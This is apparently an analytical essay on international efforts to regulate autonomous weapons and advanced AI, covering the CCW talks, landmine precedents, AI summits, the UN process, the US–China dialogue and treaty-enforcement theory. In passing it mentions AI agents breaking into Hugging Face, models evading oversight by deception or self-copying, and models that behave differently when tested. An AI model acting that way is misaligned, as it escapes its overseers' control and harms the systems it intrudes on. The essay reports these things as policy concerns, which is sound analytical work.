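The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they do not bind governments. In December 2023 it asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to gather states' views on autonomous weapons, and he published them in July 2024. Another resolution that year set up consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against.

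Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). By the opening of the November conference, he was asking them only to start negotiating, according to TRT Haber's *BM'den, "otonom silah sistemlerinin kullanımı ve yayılmasını önlemek için harekete geçme" çağrısı*. The conference did not start negotiations.

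The Assembly could open treaty talks itself, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. States finished that text within months, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

### Leaving the forum: landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters of weapons bans have twice before moved negotiations outside the CCW. In May 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. Canada responded that October by inviting willing states to sign a ban before the end of 1997, and 122 did so in Ottawa in December 1997. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations for a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway opened separate talks the following February, and states adopted a ban in Dublin 15 months later, in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave the same figure of 15 months in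 Geneva when she rejected the American five-year plan.

Both processes were fast because opponents could stay away, and the United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty. The bans still achieved a good deal. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, although mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed. Non-members also changed their behaviour somewhat. The United States used hardly any landmines after 1991, and its last maker of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

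This restraint has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions there on a large scale, and the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with both. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. According to a review paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), the treaty has strengthened the norm against these weapons, but membership has grown more slowly, one state has withdrawn, and use, transfer and production continue.

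A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states would probably have similar strengths and weaknesses. It might make investors and suppliers avoid machines that hunt people, and might stop many smaller armies from buying them, but it would not restrain the countries that are furthest ahead. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A treaty among willing states would do even less to limit the most advanced AI, because its development is so concentrated, whereas dozens of armies held landmines.

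### What a future treaty could use

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, called the text they agreed in September "a monumental result". It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. Under the text, people remain responsible for the weapon's use, and states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, and guard against operators trusting the machine too readily. Even Austria, which wanted much more, said this common understanding was no small achievement.

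However, the text sets no new limits. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had not agreed on any new prohibitions and had largely confirmed general principles of existing law. The text leaves out the ICRC's own proposals to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can predict, although the second proposal had wide support.

The landmine treaty shows how shared definitions can still be useful. Its definition of an anti-personnel mine comes almost word for word from the CCW's 1996 rules, but leaves out the word "primarily", which might have exempted mines that also had another purpose. Negotiators outside the CCW could borrow the new description of autonomous weapons in the same way and add the missing bans. But the 1996 definition took about two years of talks, so the benefit of agreed concepts does not by itself justify twelve years.

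## AI summits, the United Nations process and the US–China dialogue

Since 2023, governments have discussed AI development itself, rather than AI weapons, mainly at a series of international AI summits, in a new United Nations process, and in talks between the United States and China. None of these has produced a treaty, and no government has promised the others even a report on its largest training runs. They are therefore a weaker first step than the framework conventions that Villalobos and Maas or Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose. They still allow a rough test of the ceiling premise, because many of the same governments have met repeatedly and their later promises can be compared with their earlier ones.

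### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a joint declaration, the governments there warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to identify the risks together and to keep meeting. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

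| Summit | Who endorsed the main government text | Nearest approach to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | An intention to develop shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None |
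| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | None |

The summits' focus on safety peaked in Seoul. In Paris, the French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the main statement. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. A year later in New Delhi, both countries signed a declaration mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary initiatives.

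Leicht's essay on why preventive agreements keep failing, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, attributes the decline to the sponsors losing control. Britain was particularly interested in the safety of the most advanced models. Once more governments began to care about AI, they brought their own concerns and stopped following Britain's lead.

The summit texts attracted more signatures as they dealt less with dangerous models. Defenders of procedural-first agreements can cite this as evidence that mild terms bring states in, while critics can reply that repeated meetings don't make the terms stricter. The critics have the stronger case on the summits, because the Trump administration could sign in New Delhi without accepting anything it had objected to in Paris.

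### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The ministers in Seoul said they intended to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning points at which a model would be severely dangerous unless its developer took precautions. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit, about nine months later.

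Any limit based on danger needs a shared threshold, so this was a real step from process towards substance. To set such a limit, governments would still have had to decide what a developer must do on reaching the threshold.

Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains shared risk thresholds. AI companies filled part of the gap. In Seoul, 16 of them had promised to publish their own thresholds, and many did. Each company therefore decides for itself what counts as too dangerous, and can later revise that decision.

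The failure had several causes. China had not signed the ministers' statement, the American government changed in January 2025, and the new host had other priorities. The summits also had no formal process for following up on promises. The climate convention, by contrast, had a scheduled review and a secretariat to prepare it, which led to the Berlin decision of 1995. Each AI summit has a new host that sets a new agenda, so the Paris organisers could drop the thresholds without a vote.

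This is a fair argument for a proper framework convention, which would have kept the item on the agenda. A convention probably would not have saved the thresholds, given the new American administration's views. But the United States would have had to reject them openly, and other governments would have known the American position.

Some technical work has survived in the network that the safety institutes formed after Seoul, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), its members are developing shared approaches to measuring and evaluating AI. If governments ever take up thresholds again, they will need these methods to tell whether a model has crossed one.

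### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies, scientists and campaigners exchange views.

The Assembly gave both bodies narrow mandates. They cover only non-military AI, which excludes the uses governments most want to hide from each other. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not recommend a cap. The Dialogue has no power to adopt rules. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

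The ban on recommendations matters less than it may seem. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule, and its first report, in 1990, helped governments open the negotiations that led to the framework convention. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert assessments come before each tightening of the cuts. In both cases, though, the scientists reported to governments that were negotiating limits or could vote on them, whereas the AI panel reports to a forum that can do neither.

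The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in the week of 6 July 2026, with a preliminary report from the panel on the agenda. Under the Assembly's resolution, the formal result of a session is a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs. The second session, in New York in 2027, should go slightly further, because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These would be the first text governments have negotiated in this process since creating it, but they would concern which subjects to discuss, so at this pace binding limits are still several stages away.

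Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall were involved in the UN advisory body whose work led to the panel and the Dialogue. They call these institutions the beginning of a process and want the next step to be an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. They share the critics' urgency, and write that if the world waits for a first AI crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed". They suggest that middle powers such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could start the agency with scientific bodies and willing companies, without waiting for every state to agree. The United States and China could join later.

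But the agency would maintain a base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about risks. Chesterman and Hall say it would not license every model. A state could cooperate with it fully and still let its developers train whatever they like, so this second step would be procedural as well. It could supply the information that a limit depends on, but the limit itself would be left to a third step, which Chesterman and Hall do not describe.

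### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

A separate campaign asked governments to start with limits. In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and leading AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It called for an international agreement by the end of 2026, backed by robust enforcement, on things that AI must never do and that people must never use it for. It left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested some, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, on systems that copy themselves without permission and on systems that people cannot switch off.

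By late November 2026, with about five weeks left, no such agreement existed. At that month's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, President Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The campaign had allowed governments about 15 months. That is short, but Canada and Norway each obtained a weapons ban in roughly that time by hosting talks and letting the military powers stay away. This approach would be harder to use for AI, because an agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

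The missed deadline is weak evidence about whether procedural agreements or binding limits should come first. It doesn't support the ceiling premise, because governments never accepted the deadline and no procedural agreement led up to it. But it does count against the idea that states would accept limits if someone asked for them first, because the campaigners asked for them, with prominent supporters and a deadline, and got no further than the summits had.

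### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models.

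The two governments made a more definite agreement during Xi's visit to Washington in late September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026).

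Both parts of the agreement are procedural and leave almost everything undecided. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed an alert system before the summit for incidents that threatened national security.

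Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA described what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely case would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This had already happened that summer, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that the two leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting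 nuclear command systems.

If Triolo is right, even this modest arrangement would push both countries towards compulsory reporting under domestic law, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. Such reporting would also help anyone who later had to enforce a limit. The negotiators would still have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count, which is a smaller version of the question the Seoul states failed to settle. It is easier to answer here because it concerns events that have already happened rather than what a model might do.

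Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty in August that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But their test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months before the hotline agreement. As with the ozone layer, a limit came soon after a procedural agreement because negotiators had been working on it for years. The September fact sheet mentions no such work on a limit for AI.

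Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The ceiling premise normally describes an unintended result, but Kratsios announced the ceiling in advance. His position would allow a bilateral deal, which need not involve any global body, but it rules out the path that a framework convention would follow toward binding global limits.

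### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out what the administration expected from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text that the Treasury released, he said the two countries would exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. They would also set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents.

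None of this would restrict or slow the development of AI. Bessent's wording was also cautious. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying, "We also expect to exchange best practices". Expecting to do something is weaker than promising to do it, and best practices are not binding. Still, the speech went somewhat further than September's "exchange views", because testing before release is a specific subject on which technical staff can do useful work.

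Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

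Bessent made the most substantive claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If they did, this is a duty of result, and it is wider than the one Biden and Xi had affirmed two years earlier, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is the closest any of the three tracks has come to one of the red lines the campaigners wanted, and it is slight evidence against the ceiling premise.

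However, the agreement has no definite content yet. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a single drone strike, and in the same sentence of "major military actions", which might cover only the start of a war. The word "involved" is also loose, since it applies even to a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice. Xi's published remarks about human control are much more general and do not mention the armed forces. The two countries could have turned such an understanding into law in Geneva, but the American delegation there was opposing a binding agreement on autonomous weapons that same week.

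The understanding also covers the use of AI but not its development. Either country could keep a human in every military decision and still let its companies train models of any size. In the stark version of the deadline premise, developers lose control of a system, and a rule about who gives orders in war offers little protection against that.

The one real limit on AI development in the US–China relationship is Washington's restriction on computing power, which applies only to China. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not feature in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. Any shared cap would have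 to address these controls, because China would have little reason to accept a second restriction on top of one it already resents.

Another weakness is that the dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while both men held power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump had about two years left in office, and his party had just lost control of both chambers of Congress. The American record on the Paris Agreement suggests that a successor could easily drop the arrangement, which is not even a treaty. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

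### Shared terms before red lines

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to China's security ministry, argues for putting process first. He would rather the United States and China agree on a common vocabulary for AI risks, and on levels of response to them, than set a red line.

Graded levels are attractive because governments can agree on the low ones while they still argue about the high ones. Suppose the two countries classed an agent that escapes from a test and reaches outside computers as a level-two event, and agreed that level two requires a warning within a day. Neither would have to say whether superintelligence is near or what size of training run is too large. To set a red line, governments have to answer such questions first, and if they put the line in the wrong place, they must either enforce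 a bad rule or be seen to ignore it. Experience with incidents could also show them where a line belongs. The two governments also need a shared vocabulary, since they use different names for their own dialogue.

Whether this would ever lead to limits depends on what the highest level requires. If every level only requires governments to notify and consult, the scheme is entirely procedural. If the highest level obliges a government to halt a training run, the scheme contains a substantive limit with an agreed trigger, which makes Liu's approach fairly similar to a red line. Negotiators would therefore eventually have to decide whether to accept such an obligation. A graded scheme lets them postpone that decision, which is useful if trust grows in the meantime but dangerous if AI advances faster than trust does.

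Several American specialists made similar arguments at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", such as discussing incidents that were already public, and expanding from there without first negotiating what each side must disclose. He also valued official talks because they signal to people in China that the leadership approves of engagement on AI. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model at this stage because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

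Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding either side, which is the hardest point for critics to answer. Engineers could compare methods for assessing whether humans might lose control of a model, for testing models that behave differently when they detect a test, and for building enclosures that reliably contain them. If Chinese and American developers both learned to contain their agents better, the world would be safer even if the dialogue went no further, whereas the objection treats procedure as worthless unless limits follow.

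Sheehan's argument holds only as far as the methods work and the companies use them. A laboratory in a hurry can learn about a better test and skip it, and there may be no method to share for systems much more capable than today's. The argument is strong for accidents like those seen in 2026 and weaker for the stark version of the deadline premise.

Leicht is sceptical about both sequences. He argues that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is, so early agreements lose their value. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from officials and reopened what had been settled, and the law nearly failed. An agreed vocabulary might be reopened in the same way. If the two countries spent three years defining the risks of cyberattacks and then mass unemployment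 became the urgent problem, different ministries would start again.

Leicht expects useful agreements to come from late-night meetings between leaders during crises, and wants experts to have short, separate proposals ready for those meetings. The US–China channel partly fits his account because it followed a summer of incidents, but those incidents led to another procedure rather than a limit. Leaders in a worse crisis would probably still find that procedure useful.

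### Whether the relationship can bear more

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the present US–China relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

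McGuire's account and the ceiling premise both imply that an agreement will get stuck, but for different reasons. According to the ceiling premise, it gets stuck because it started with process. McGuire attributes the problem to the rivalry between the two countries, which would have made them just as unwilling to accept limits if the talks had opened with limits. Critics can therefore use his view to predict that the dialogue won't lead to a cap, but not to recommend negotiating limits first, at least between these two governments, unless they can say what would make the rivals agree.

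Bessent has given an American version of the same reasoning. In May he said he did not think there would be any discussions with China if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After Shenzhen he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If his remarks describe the administration's policy, the United States is talking to China because it is ahead, and it intends to stay ahead.

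The American lead may be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. Benchmark scores are a crude measure, and the gap in practice may be larger. But if the trend is real, it makes McGuire's obstacle worse in the short term, because it gives China more reason to think it can catch up and the United States more reason to fear a pause.

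Parity between the United States and China could eventually make binding limits easier to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and neither side expected to win by building more. Each could also count the other's missile silos from space. American and Chinese officials do not yet have a comparable way to check what the other country's companies are training, and exchanging test methods would not give them one.

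## Why some processes produced limits and others did not

Governments agreed on binding limits for ozone, acid rain and climate change within six years of the first agreement on each, but they have not agreed on any for autonomous weapons or AI development.

| Case | First agreement | First substantive limit | Years between | How states decide | Pivotal states | Cost of the limit | Shock or substitute |
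|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 | Consensus if possible; two-thirds vote for later cuts | A few | Modest next to the expected benefit | Ozone hole; substitutes in prospect |
| Acid rain | Geneva convention, 1979 | Helsinki Protocol, 1985 | 5.7 | Willing states signed, others stayed out | Several large emitters | Low for most that joined | Dying forests in West Germany |
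| Climate | Framework convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5.6 | Consensus | Many, above all the United States and China | High and spread across the economy | Neither before Kyoto; cheap solar power much later |
| Autonomous weapons | Informal talks, 2014 | None | None after 12 | Consensus | The main military powers | A possible military disadvantage | Neither |
| AI development | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | None | None after 3 | Joint statements by willing states | The United States and China | Uncertain, possibly very high | Attack on Hugging Face in 2026; no substitute |

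A pivotal state here is one whose refusal would leave a limit with little effect. The entries for pivotal states and cost are rough judgements. The Kyoto Protocol counts as a limit even though the United States never ratified it and it set no cap for China.

The decision rule explains less of this pattern than critics of consensus might expect, because the conference that adopted the Kyoto Protocol also worked by consensus. The pattern fits better with what pivotal states expected to lose. They accepted limits when they expected to lose little, and refused or abandoned limits that threatened an important advantage. But the cases differ in several ways at once. In the ozone case, there were few pivotal states, the expected losses were modest, a shock occurred and substitutes were likely, so nobody can tell from that case alone which factor mattered most. Political scientists have tried to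 explain these differences with general theories and larger samples of treaties.

### Learning and enforcement

One theory holds that states learn to make deeper commitments over time. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) openly assume that states tend to keep their agreements, since nobody can verify the overall level of compliance. As Downs (1998) summarises their argument in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, most violations come from vague treaty language, weak administration, or the time that social and economic change takes. Governments should therefore respond mainly with more transparency, better dispute settlement, and technical and financial help, rather than punishment.

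Other scholars go further and expect a regime to change what its members want, as governments that keep meeting and sharing information come to see the benefits of stricter rules. Downs calls these scholars "transformationalists" and lists the design they recommend: nearly universal membership, soft initial duties with few targets or timetables, decisions by near-unanimity, and no coercive enforcement. These features fit together because reluctant states must take part before anyone can persuade them, and they will join only if joining is safe. A procedural-first agreement has a very similar design.

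Bodansky and Diringer give examples of regimes that grew. The European Court of Human Rights began work eight years after governments adopted the human rights convention in 1950. It took another two years to decide its first case, and eight more to find its first violation. By 1970 it had issued nine judgments, but by 2010 it was deciding more than 1,500 cases a year. Bodansky and Diringer attribute this growth largely to governments' increasing trust in the judges. The trade regime also grew, from a provisional agreement with no system for settling disputes into the World Trade Organization, whose panels could make binding decisions.

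However, neither example started with procedure alone. The human rights convention prohibited torture from the beginning, and the trade agreement recorded tariff cuts that 23 countries had negotiated. Their members later added enforcement to limits that already existed. Bodansky and Diringer also cite the voluntary rules on trade in hazardous chemicals, which became binding in 1998. But the central requirement, that exporters obtain the informed consent of the importing country, did not change. Acid rain is a better example for defenders of procedural-first agreements, because monitoring came before limits.

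The rival theory holds that deep cooperation needs enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly comply with their treaties and that enforcement is rare. But they argue that this is weak evidence about whether enforcement matters, because states often write treaties that require very little of them. One of their examples, quoted in Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, is a plan to protect the Mediterranean. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, so a country could comply fully and pollute as before.

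Low compliance rates can also mislead. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu point out in *Political Science Research on International Law* (2011) that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low formal compliance. If ten states promise to halve their emissions and each cuts them by 40%, all ten are in breach, but they have done far more than ten states that kept a promise to file reports.

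Enforcement theorists think some agreements can work without penalties. Downs separates problems where a country can gain by cheating from coordination problems, where each side does best by following the common rule. His examples of coordination include procedures for notifying other countries of a nuclear accident. The incident channel between the United States and China is fairly similar, since both governments would usually want a warning to get through. Years of successful use would therefore be weak evidence that either government would obey a cap on training. The comparison is imperfect, because a government might hide an incident that exposed a military project.

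### Why a deeper limit needs more enforcement

Downs notes that deterring a violation takes a larger penalty when it saves a state $20 million than when it saves $2 million.

Suppose two states can each cut back on a harmful activity, and every unit either one cuts is worth 6 to each of them. Each state makes its cheapest cuts first, so its first unit costs 1, the second 3, the third 5, and the next three 7, 9 and 11. Without a treaty, each state would cut three units, because the fourth would cost it 7 and bring it only 6. Together they would do best by cutting six units each, since every unit is worth 12 to the pair and the sixth costs 11.

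The table shows what each state gets under treaties of different strictness. A state cheats if it cuts only the three units it would have cut without a treaty, while the other state obeys the treaty.

| Units each state must cut | Payoff to each if both comply | Payoff to a cheat | Gain from cheating | Loss per round if the treaty collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 33 | 1 | 5 |
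| 5 | 35 | 39 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 36 | 45 | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, for example, two compliant states cut twelve units between them. Each gains 72 and pays 36, which leaves 36. If one cheats, the total cut falls to nine units, so the cheat gains 54 and pays only 9. The state that complied also gains 54 but pays 36, which leaves it with 18, less than the 27 it would have had with no treaty.

States would do three units on their own, so a treaty that requires three will have perfect compliance without enforcement, and no effect. A treaty that requires four goes one unit beyond that, and a fine of just over 1 is enough to deter violations. A treaty that requires six goes three times as far beyond what states would do anyway, but it needs a fine nine times as large.

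When no court can fine a state for cheating, the other state can threaten to stop complying too, which would return both to three units. At four units this threat is strong, because one round without the treaty would wipe out the gains from five rounds of undetected cheating. At six units, it would wipe out the gains from only one. A deeper limit therefore needs faster detection, or governments that care more about the future.

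The figures are invented, and this last result depends on each further cut costing more than the one before. If every unit cost the same, the gain from cheating and the loss from a collapse would grow in proportion, and retaliation would deter cheating equally well however deep the cuts were. Rising costs are realistic for pollution and plausible for AI, where a developer would give up its least valuable training runs first.

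The threat of retaliation also deters cheating only if retaliation could still offset the cheater's gain. If a government thought that one secret training run would give it a lasting military lead, its rival's threat to resume training would not deter it. An AI cap would then depend on detecting the run before it finished.

### Testing the theories on fifty treaties

Downs reports on a 1997 conference paper in which he and colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five were worded too vaguely to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts.

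They then gave each agreement a score for enforcement and a score for depth, meaning how much countries' behaviour had changed since they signed. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would mean they rose exactly in step. States evidently attach penalties to their more demanding treaties. As Downs acknowledges, this shows only that governments believe, perhaps wrongly, that penalties are useful.

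The measure of depth also overstates the effect of treaties, because it compares behaviour after signing with behaviour at signing and so includes changes that would have happened anyway. The 1985 sulphur protocol would count as deep by this measure, although many of its members were already cutting emissions.

A second test bears directly on the ceiling premise. Of the fifty agreements, fourteen had every feature of the transformationalist design when states signed them. Seven others began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states over time. The median agreement among these seven was 53% deeper than the median transformationalist one, and the difference remained significant after Downs and his colleagues controlled for the number of members. Nearly a third of the transformationalist agreements appeared to have achieved nothing.

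Membership of the strict agreements also grew, by 308% on average, which casts doubt on the fear that strong enforcement keeps newcomers away. Bernauer and colleagues later found something similar in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Very specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance increased it. The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries fits the finding on assistance well.

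This is the best systematic evidence for the ceiling premise, but twenty-one agreements are a small sample, and Downs calls the depth scale crude. The average growth of 308% could come partly from agreements that started with only a few members. More than two thirds of the soft agreements achieved something, so a soft start is a handicap but does not always leave a regime stuck.

The finding also gives only limited support to a limits-first treaty among all states, because the successful agreements left reluctant countries out at the beginning. Downs says starting with a smaller group works only if that group gains a good deal from acting alone. His counterexample is an agreement among developing countries to ban missile defence research, which would achieve almost nothing because other countries do the research. A cap on AI training without the United States or China would have the same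 weakness. A cap that only those two accepted would fit his model better, but it would require the two most reluctant states to go first.

### Which theory fits the cases

The two theories explain the failure of the Kyoto caps differently. Bodansky and Diringer suggest that the climate regime may have deepened too fast, before its members had time to develop trust. On this view, governments should have spent longer on reports and reviews. In *A Tale of Two Architectures* (2012), Bodansky welcomed the return to national pledges because they would give countries time to learn from experience, but he added that pledges alone were unlikely to deliver the necessary cuts.

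Speed does not convincingly explain the different outcomes. The ozone treaty went from convention to cuts in less than half the time the climate treaty took, and its members still tightened it repeatedly. More years of reporting alone would not have met the US Senate's main complaint about the Kyoto Protocol, that developing countries had no caps.

The enforcement theory explains Kyoto better. Canada faced a costly cap and a penalty it could avoid by leaving, so it left. The Montreal Protocol required less of its pivotal states relative to what they gained, and backed its cuts with restrictions on trade with non-members. Acid rain fits the theory less well. The 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides had no penalties, yet two separate studies found that it reduced emissions somewhat. States can evidently make modest cuts without enforcement, though deeper cuts might have needed it.

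Downs thinks that changes in prices and technology usually do more than discussion to change what governments want. Countries around the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based drilling fluids for oil and gas wells once drillers had a water-based alternative. Reconnaissance satellites made arms control easier by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground. He also cites substitutes for CFCs, although many were still only a prospect when governments agreed to cut CFCs.

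For AI, the nearest equivalents would be a cheap way to verify training runs or a way to build capable systems that stay under control. Governments could fund research on both without waiting for a treaty.

### How a floor becomes a ceiling

A weak first step can hold back later ones in several ways, though critics usually describe the ceiling premise as a matter of momentum. The evidence is stronger for some of these ways than for others.

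A process can relieve political pressure. Governments that face demands to act can point to the talks, while campaigners and sympathetic ministries spend their time on the next session. The autonomous weapons talks seem to have had this effect. On landmines, states that wanted a treaty left the same forum within months of a weak result, but supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have stayed in it for twelve years. The talks themselves may be one reason they have stayed, although they may also doubt that a treaty without the military powers would achieve much. The pressure has not disappeared, since 163 states voted for negotiations in October 2026.

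Willing states lose time when they wait for unwilling ones, even if the talks do no other harm. Downs suggests that European integration might have been much slower if France and Germany had brought a reluctant Britain into a loose arrangement in the 1950s. He also observes that many talks change nobody's mind, such as those over Cyprus and between the two Koreas.

Consensus rules also give the least willing member a veto. Laurens argues that states update environmental treaties late or not at all partly because they need consensus among countries with very different interests. Russia's use of consensus in Geneva is the clearest example, and the climate conferences have the same weakness. The other regimes found ways around it. The ozone treaty allows a two-thirds majority to tighten existing limits, and countries that opposed the 30% sulphur cut did not join it. Consensus is most damaging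 when reluctant states cannot easily stand aside, or when the limit is pointless without them.

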